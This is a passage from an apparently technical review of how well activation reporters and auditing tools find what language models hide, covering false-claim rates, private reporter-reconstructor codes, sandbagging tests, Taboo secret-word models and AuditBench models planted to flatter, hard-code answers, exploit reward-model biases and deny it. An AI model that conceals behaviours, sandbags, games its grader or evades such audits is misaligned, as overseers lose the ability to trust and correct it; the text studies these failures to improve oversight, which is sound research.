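Their vault example suggests what may be the best argument for the standard. Because the AI system searches for plans that look good, it will tend to find the ones on which the reporter is wrong. Suppose the reporter misses tampering in only one plan in 1,000. A system that considers 10,000 plans will find about ten that involve tampering and still pass. If tampering makes the video look better, the search will pick one of those ten, so the reporter's average accuracy of 99.9% offers little protection.

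A method that only usually works can still help people if its errors differ from the ones they already make. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's own output. If the output is wrong 10% of the time, the probe is wrong 25% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions. A person who investigates those cases and resolves them correctly will leave only 2.5% of all answers wrong. A human simulator would help much less with such a review, because it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer.

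A counterexample also doesn't show how likely a failure is. In late 2021, Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Waiting for one would mean not using tools that can already find some problems.

The two standards suit different uses. An auditor who examines a finished model and follows up each suspicious claim can gain a lot from a reporter that is often wrong, as long as nobody trained the model or chose its outputs using the reporter's verdicts. Once a developer uses those verdicts as a reward, or to choose among thousands of plans, the process tends to favor outputs that exploit the reporter's mistakes. An average error rate measured before then is weak evidence of how the reporter will perform.

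## Checking a reporter's claims one by one

An auditor can't tell from an average error rate, even a good one, which claims in a report are true. Each claim that matters needs to be tested separately, and it makes sense to start with the test that takes the least compute. A judge model can compare a claim with the transcript in a single call. Testing whether the reconstruction depends on the claim takes a few more runs of the reconstructor, and testing whether the claim predicts the subject model's behaviour can take hundreds of samples.

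### Comparing claims with the input text

Lek and colleagues also used their judge model to check claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models against the source text. The judge had to quote the relevant words of the source to call a claim supported or contradicted.

| Subject model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Correct on text properties |
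| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

For the last column, the judge read only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. It did well even though at least three quarters of the claims had failed when checked against the text. For example, if a description correctly identifies a Korean court chronicle but invents four names, four of its five claims fail, but a reader still learns the topic.

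Some of these failures may not be errors, because the judge marks a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. A correct guess about the author could therefore count against the reporter. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a more lenient measure, the share of correct claims among those that Claude Opus 4.8 can grade as correct or incorrect. This leaves out predictions about how the text continues and anything the model can't check. The two studies' rates are therefore not comparable, and neither covers claims about the subject model's reasoning.

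Anthropic's researchers trust broad claims more than details, and repeated claims more than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 reporter on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often the claims made at the final token had already appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so a reporter that makes a mistake at one token could easily repeat it at the next, and repeated claims are not independent confirmations. The researchers tested these rules of thumb only on claims about the input text, so we don't know how well they work for claims about what the model is thinking.

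### Attempts to reduce false claims

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* adds

β · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, where s is a judge's score from 1 to 9. The extra reward therefore runs from −β to β, and the researchers chose β so that it accounts for about half the variation in the total. The judge's instructions give almost no credit for vague statements, so if descriptions became vague under this reward, it was probably because a wrong detail costs more than a missing one. Limiting the reward to the last 50 steps raised a vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

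Flow-NLA's likelihood reward also lowers the share of unsupported claims. Choosing among several finished descriptions helps less. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions sampled for each activation. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because truthful descriptions were rare among the samples.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. Its system, AVPO, first reconstructs the source text from one activation without receiving any question. A different model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, the cause could be poor reading or poor answering. With AVPO, an auditor can compare the reconstruction with the source text.

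AVPO's training begins with supervised reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues then sample eight reconstructions per activation, score each on gist, details, and correct names and numbers, and train the system to favor high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B on texts of up to 64 tokens, this second stage raised the score on gist questions from 0.42 to 0.59 and the score on details from 0.50 to 0.62. The best question-answering reporter scored 0.45 on gist and 0.53 on details.

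These gains came with more repetition. The share of reconstructions in which repeated phrases made up at least half the text rose from under 1% to 28%. Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's scoring biases. On clinical summaries, which were not in the training data, a different judge found that AVPO invented patient names far less often than question-answering reporters did.

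AVPO is designed for text inversion. Its rewards compare the reconstruction with the source text, so they don't encourage it to report anything the subject model inferred that isn't in the text. It is useful for measuring how much of the text an activation preserves, but much less useful for eliciting latent knowledge.

### Changing one claim and rebuilding the activation

For reporters trained by reconstruction, an auditor can change a single claim and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. Dingeto did this in July 2026 for 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He scored each description by

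r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

where h is the activation with the average subtracted, ĥ is its reconstruction, and f is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A language model then replaced one claim in the description z with a false alternative, giving z′, and the effect of the claim is

Δr = r(z) − r(z′)

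Dingeto calls a claim grounded if Δr exceeds a threshold. The original descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Random variation is too small to mask a large effect, since 95% of the changes in a noise test were smaller than 0.017.

The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a related test with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the reconstruction score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the test of changing a claim is equally insensitive, the true share would be 7 or 8%, which is still low. Descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, as the carrot description did with "rabbit", so changing one claim may leave the same information elsewhere in the description.

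The first model Dingeto used for editing changed exactly one claim in only 68.4% of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures use edits from a different model, which made clean edits 99.3% of the time.

If the individual details hardly matter, something else must account for the high score. Dingeto altered whole descriptions to find out what.

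| Change to the description | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor apparently relies on the general meaning of many words together. The specific facts may also be largely missing from the activation. A linear probe recovered them with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the true value was among the 50 words that the subject model's output layer would rank highest. It was there in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads and in 10.1% at the last layer tested, so reading a later layer might recover some of the missing details, but not most.

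Dingeto also tried to train the reporter to make more grounded claims. Its training score improved, but the share of grounded claims did not. The reporter had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised its score.

### When the reconstruction depends on a false claim

A grounded claim can still be false. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on 120,000 artificial stories built from a template, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass. The reporter's description put her at the market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Changing the false details, "market" and "mirror", lowered the score by 0.10 and 0.11, while changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01.

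In this story, the reporter and reconstructor seem to have developed a private code. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, and Dingeto exposed them by scoring the descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor. For the coded parts of the stories, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims mostly stayed grounded. So an auditor should repeat the test with an independent reconstructor before treating a drop in the score as support for a claim.

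### Training the subject model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the subject model instead of the reporter. During training, small linear classifiers ("heads") read the model's activations and predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a given word appeared recently. The model's loss becomes

L = L_text + w · L_heads

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and w sets the weight of the heads. To lower this loss, the model has to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

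In the artificial stories, making the chosen facts fully readable raised the text loss by 0.001 nats, and newly trained reporters stated those facts correctly almost every time. Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero given the uncertainty. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a 15 to 22% increase in perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about each token.

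The reporter for the 64-word version was still unreliable. About 44% of the words it stated were in the text, compared with 6% for a reporter of an ordinary Pythia. A new probe was more reliable, separating true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model.

The probe's advantage was larger when false words were chosen to game the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with whichever absent word damaged the reconstruction least. This avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would cause, so the reconstruction score was nearly useless for detecting the false words. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 on the RECAP model and 0.508, no better than chance, on the ordinary one.

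RECAP has several limits as a tool for oversight. It gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list, so developers have to know in advance what they will want to check. It also has to be maintained during further training. When Dingeto continued training without the heads, a new probe's accuracy at identifying one of the chosen words fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps. Using the heads on every tenth step kept it at about 89%. Finally, altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a readable fact is not necessarily one that the model uses.

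### Asking whether the reporter needed the activation

A claim can also pass a comparison with the text because the reporter used text inversion or its general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define privileged information as information that can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They examine whether the usual tests of reporters require such information.

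Their simplest control gives a language model the input text and the question, but no activations. They applied it to the factual questions on which the LatentQA reporter had beaten linear probes. They also trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 8.8 million passages to recover input text from activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions using the recovered text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

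| Question | LatentQA reporter | Original text only | Text recovered from activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

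The reporter does no better on average than a model that never receives an activation, so its success on these questions is not evidence that it reads anything beyond the text. The recovered texts were imperfect but good enough to answer from. This shows that the reporter could get the same score by text inversion, but doesn't prove that it works that way.

Li and colleagues then built a test that a model can't solve from the text alone. They fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people and asked existing reporters about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fit what a reader might guess from the name. The LatentQA reporter named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the text. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, these figures fell to 3% and 2%. With both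 invented names and invented attributes, the reporter got every question wrong.

The shuffled version also shows that the reporter was relying on the names instead. Its answers matched the original attributes, which it could guess from the names, better than the shuffled attributes the subject model had learned.

In the reverse experiment, the reporter had learned the invented facts and the subject model had not. A reporter that only described the subject model's knowledge should have failed completely. The LatentQA reporter gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses could explain some of these results, but even the list of possible answers must have come from the reporter. An auditor could easily mistake such an answer for something the subject model was hiding.

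These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and two kinds of reporter, one trained on LatentQA and one untrained. Other reporters have narrowly passed similar tests. Activation oracles recovered a few facts about fictional people, and NLAs sometimes named a fine-tuned model's hidden word from text that was identical for every model.

A reporter can also help a model that already has the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language under 32 wordings of the prompt. For almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader could get the information without a reporter. How useful a reporter is therefore depends on who would otherwise read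 the text, and the fairest baseline is the best reader the auditor has.

### Editing a description and watching behaviour

A claim about the subject model's reasoning usually has no source text to check it against, but it may have consequences for the model's behavior. One way to test these is to edit the claim, rebuild the activation from the edited text, and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In the carrot couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the rhyme, but the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem.

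Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. According to the NLA descriptions, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward and was still weighing both options.

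The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the line of code. As in the couplet experiment, they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the subject model's activation at that token, but this time they averaged the difference over five descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. It always produced a number. The edit contains no word for the model to repeat, so it seems to have changed something that the model uses to choose its answer.

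The result is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words about rewards into a vector with the appropriate effect, but weaker evidence that the reporter found the belief about rewards in the activation. Anyone who had read the system prompt could have written "even is rewarded", and the reconstructor might have produced much the same vector from that sentence. A random vector is also an easy control to beat, and a vector from an unrelated edit of the same description would be a harder one.

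The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through the public version of the model. In the couplet experiment, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. An edit may fail because the claim is false or because the auditor chose the wrong layer, token or strength.

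### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Changing the prompt is a more natural test because it doesn't involve the reporter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, a pipeline that does this on a large scale. It takes ordinary prompts, samples 30 responses to each, and has an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, each time editing the prompt, sampling new responses and measuring how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.

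In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error in a function for random numbers. The investigator suspected that misleading parameter names were the cause. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. This prediction can be tested even though nobody knows exactly why the model made the mistake.

To evaluate reporters, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It predicted no better with any of these tools than from the transcript alone. The result was the same across two subject models, three families of predictor and many ways of encouraging better use of the tools.

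The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma case, the NLA's description described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed towards the parameter names. Other outputs missed the cause or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were already in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

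*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe could detect the influence of hints that NLA descriptions never mentioned.

This negative result matters most for claims about motives. Suppose we read in a report that a model considered a security bypass legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass had it considered it illegitimate, which is a prediction about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, and that the experiments don't directly test claims about what a model believed, which auditors often want to know. Still, the lack of benefit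 where causes are simple and checkable is discouraging for harder cases.

The researchers had more success when they used the experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each to predict from a transcript whether an edit would change its own behaviour. Both models became substantially better at judging whether a hint had affected their answers, although the training data included no such hints. These models read text, so their success doesn't show that a reporter could learn the same skill from activations.

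### Running generated examples through the subject model

Another way to check what an activation represents is to write new text that should produce a similar one. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to do this in November 2026. It receives a vector v and writes a short text x, which the subject model then reads. The score is

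s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the subject model's activation at token t. They call the system a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. Its reward comes from the subject model's own activations, so there is no reconstructor with which it could develop a private code, and anyone with the subject model can check an example by running it once.

The subject model was Qwen3.6-27B. For activations from new texts, a single example reached an average cosine of 0.80 with the mean activation subtracted, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. Searching 10 million tokens of existing text gave 0.60, and NLA descriptions gave 0.64 to 0.74 when the subject model read them as ordinary text. The examples were about as fluent as the original passages.

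A cosine of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the vector's squared length unaccounted for, since 1 − 0.87² = 0.24. A plan or suspicion could be in that remainder. The score shows that the example produces a similar activation, but the auditor still has to decide which of the example's properties matter.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this by building vectors for 334 known concepts. A judge read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. The judge was right 95.8% of the time with MAEM examples, 92.8% with NLA descriptions and 61.4% with passages found by searching. The MAEM and NLA scores did not differ significantly, but the MAEM texts were a quarter as long.

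The NLA did better than the MAEM at naming ideas that a prompt implies without stating. One prompt described letters that stopped after a telegram and a ration book in a drawer, and the target was "war". The MAEM produced text about a man who didn't come back from the war. For 28% of 102 such prompts, at least one of the MAEM's eight texts contained the target word, compared with 48% for the NLA. On 92 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the figures were 50% for the MAEM and 81% for the NLA.

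The method also has limits. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 sparse autoencoder features, each with a known activation threshold. Eight examples were enough to activate 89% of the features, but 64 examples failed to activate 6.5%. Failures were common for features related to position, such as those for lists and tables, and rare for those related to topics. The examples for a feature also resembled one another. Descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. If all the examples for an activation are about shipwrecks, an auditor may conclude that it represents shipwrecks when it represents disasters in general.

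### Turning a question into a test

Many claims that interest auditors are too vague to check in any of these ways. For example, "the model sandbags" means that it deliberately underperforms, which could describe many different behaviours. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan to have an AI assistant translate each such claim into a short Python program that runs an experiment on the subject model.

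His program for sandbagging works as follows:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. A judge rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports sandbagging if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

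To find out where a model sandbags, the assistant would look for kinds of task that make the program report sandbagging. Steinhardt hypothesizes that such programs can express any well-defined question about oversight. Transluce plans to train the assistant on the results of many of these programs. Running the code gives the correct answer, so this training needs no human labels and avoids the problem of labellers misjudging the cases that matter most.

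A program's result is certain only in a narrow sense, because the program may not measure what the question is about. A model might answer more cautiously when it sees the label, and the judge might rate caution as lack of skill. A model that recognises evaluations without a label might underperform in both conditions, and the program would find no difference. Someone still has to check that the criterion fits the claim, though reading twenty lines of code is easier than judging an unexplained verdict.

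Searching many kinds of task for sandbagging also risks finding it by chance. Suppose a model never sandbags and its ratings vary independently from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two averages of 20 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.63, so it will exceed 1.5 by chance in about 0.9% of cases. An assistant that tries 1,000 kinds of task would find about nine apparent examples of sandbagging, and most of them would disappear if it ran the program again on new tasks of the same kinds.

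## Trials on models that withhold what they know

A hidden behaviour is easier to study when researchers have planted it themselves. They can fine-tune a model to keep a particular secret, run a reporter on its activations, and check whether the secret appears in the report. They can also use these trials to compare the reporter with simpler methods, including asking the model directly.

### The Taboo model

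Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained models to play a version of the board game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. They made 20 models from Gemma 2 9B, each with a different common noun as its secret word. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints and guesses wrong. The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the model must infer it from what the hints have in common. The model also learns to deny the user's guesses, and it still does so when a guess is right.

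The researchers then tried to get the words out, with ten attempts per model.

| Method | Word found in at least one of ten attempts | Correct attempts overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Use trick prompts written by another AI | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Begin the model's reply with "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Let another model guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
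| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, where the secret word often had a high probability although the model never wrote it. They averaged each word's probability over the whole reply and discarded the words the model had written. They ranked sparse autoencoder features in a similar way.

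Both tools found traces of a word that the model would not give when asked. But Gemma 3 12B identified the word for 95% of the models just by reading their hints. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect that to work on a model that is hiding an objective, since nothing would prompt it to give hints. Taboo can therefore test whether a tool can find a secret, but it's a poor test of whether the tool is needed.

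### Activation oracles on three kinds of secret

Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on Taboo models and on two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One, also based on Gemma, was trained on conversations with users of a single gender. It tailors its answers to that gender but denies knowing it. The other, based on Llama-3.3-70B, receives an instruction in base64, a standard text encoding, and follows it without mentioning it.

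The prompts in this trial are direct requests for the secret, and the models reply without revealing it. The oracle receives a single question and the activations from the prompt. The baselines are pipelines of one to four steps that other researchers tuned by hand for each secret.

The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the older interpretability tools. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also beat the best method that doesn't use activations on two of the three kinds of secret. That method makes the model write the user's next message, starting from a phrase such as "The secret is...".

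The best older tool, which was based on the logit lens, succeeded in only 4% of attempts here, while the logit lens had found the word in 16.5% of attempts in the original Taboo study. One likely reason is that a model has to use its word to give a hint but can turn down a direct question without using it. The models in this trial had also seen 90% ordinary chat during fine-tuning, which the researchers included so that the secret would not leave an artificially obvious trace. Such details affect the results a lot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a standard oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time.

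The oracle's lead over the older tools on Taboo is fairly convincing, since the word isn't in the prompt and the oracle never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The encoded instruction is a weaker test because base64 is easy to decode, and a reporter could in principle recover the instruction by text inversion.

### Reading the difference between a model and its original

An auditor who also has the original model can have a reporter describe the difference between its activations and the fine-tuned model's, as the oracles did for models trained on bad advice. Whatever the two models represent in the same way cancels out, which should leave what the fine-tuning changed. This helps only if the reporter can interpret a subtracted vector, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested NLAs on word analogies. They added the activations for words such as "king" and "woman", subtracted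 the one for "man", and looked for "queen" in the description. Across four models, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted one. Even in analogies where the activation for the word in the place of "woman" never led to the target on its own, 77 to 82% of the descriptions named the target, so the NLAs weren't just free-associating from that word.

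They then took 20 Taboo copies of each model and described the differences on neutral prompts, which neither mentioned the secret nor asked for it. The NLAs recovered the secret word for most copies. The best positions were mostly before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. The model computes the activations there before it processes the user's message, so an auditor would not need a clever question or any reply from the model. Positions inside the user's message revealed the word less often, mostly in under 30% of cases, but there were fewer secret words that they never revealed.

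"Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up often in descriptions of every copy, so finding "book" in one is weak evidence that the model is hiding that word. The researchers noticed this because they had counted how often each copy's descriptions named the other copies' secrets. An auditor with only one suspect model couldn't make this comparison and would need another way to learn which words the NLA tends to produce.

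In a harder trial, the fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice, and an AI agent had to work out what had changed. The comparison included the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which needs no training and combines several older tools. Another agent saw no activations but could send up to five prompts to the two models. A grader scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

| Bad advice about | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
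| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Every method that used activations did better on average than prompting. The ranking among those methods is less certain, because there were only three models and the oracle came first on one and third on another. In the similar trial by Karvonen and colleagues, ADL and the oracle had both averaged 2. Half of the fine-tuning data in that trial was ordinary chat, which may explain the lower scores.

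The NLA's main problem was its writing style. Its descriptions tended to open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Such a label appeared in nearly every description, but the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some, so the agent mistook the label for the main finding.

### The auditing game

For the harder task of finding a motive rather than a word, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing experiment. It had been trained on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training had taught the variant to act on 47 of the biases and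 to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wins if it discovers that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Listing the habits isn't enough. In earlier experiments, auditors had succeeded by tracing the habits to documents in the training data. Developers can't count on doing this, because the relevant documents might be very rare, or the habits might not come from any particular documents.

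Anthropic reports that the auditor won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. It won less than 3% of the time without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to include chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases".

That is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts. At a win rate of 13%, ten independent attempts would include at least one win about 75% of the time, but outside a game the auditor wouldn't know which of the ten reports to believe.

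The NLA's advantage depended on what else the auditor had.

- With all of the training data, the NLA also raised the win rate.
- With only the pretraining data, which contained the made-up paper, searching the data worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.
- Auditors with only the pretraining data did better than those with everything. When the later training data was available, they mostly searched there, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from it.

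The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found either, but it helped connect a habit to its cause.

The NLA may not have read this cause from the activations. The researchers trained it only on generic text, but it began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the made-up paper. Li and colleagues found that a reporter sometimes answered from its own knowledge when the subject model lacked that knowledge, and the NLA could also have drawn on its own knowledge here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA's initial weights carry this knowledge, and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the misaligned model had learned.

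One finding suggests that the output of the NLAs does depend on the activations. Output from NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while output from those that read two-thirds of the way up didn't, although it often mentioned particular biases. If the NLA were only drawing on knowledge in its own weights, the layer should have made less difference. Running the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test. The source of a true claim matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe, though it may not matter to an auditor looking for leads.

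### AuditBench

Success on one planted motive might not carry over to others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers as solutions to programming problems.

The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, using either 40,000 documents that describe it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The models confessed too readily, so the researchers had another model rewrite the confessions to remove the revealing parts. They trained some models on the rewritten replies alone and others also against the original confessions, which made it harder to get those models to reveal what they were hiding.

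The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if at least one is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
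| Making the model write user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automatic testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. But they scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat, when they had no helper to produce varied inputs.

Activation oracles were among the best tools that use activations. For each model, they answered five queries about every token of 50 generic prompts. The investigator did better with them than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is weak evidence by itself, since a useless tool would do better on at least 8 of 14 about 40% of the time by chance. But for some models the improvement was much too large to be chance. One set of models argues against regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific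 laws. For one of these models, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15, so even here the activations weren't necessary.

The models' training mattered as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents and then only on rewritten replies, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that were also trained not to confess, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and were then trained not to confess.

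This is a bad sign for audits of models that conceal things competently. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods most resembles the way a future model might come to hide something, so they recommend testing tools on all of them. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of what a model represents.

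### Making the model report on itself

The AuditBench models can sometimes disclose their hidden behaviours, so another approach is to train them to do so. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. The subject model acts as its own reporter, so no activations have to pass between two models.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested an adapter with AuditBench's investigator and found that it outperformed every other method, whether or not the method used activations. The adapter had learned from models with six categories of behaviour. The AuditBench models differ from these in what they do and how they were trained, so the adapter didn't succeed by memorising the answers. The AuditBench models had also been trained not to confess.

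An adapter produces the model's description of its general habits, while an oracle or NLA can be applied to a single token, for example to find out what the model represented when it issued a command. On this evidence, an auditor looking for a planted habit should probably try the adapter first, but the adapter would be less help in explaining one strange action in a long transcript.

The adapter also depends on the model having learned something about itself that it can put into words. AuditBench models met this condition before they were trained to resist, since they often admitted their behaviour when asked. A model might have less to report if its unwanted behaviours had developed without any description of them or any single purpose behind them.

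### Accurate evidence that doesn't help

Some tools in AuditBench produced relevant evidence but still didn't help the investigator. For the model that hard-codes answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is very close to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also misinterpreted evidence from conversations, taking one model's steadily rising enthusiasm for flattery.

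A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it had transcripts from the automatic testing agent, it asked the model only about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. The raw output of the oracles and the sparse autoencoders was too long and noisy to use until Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it in several stages.

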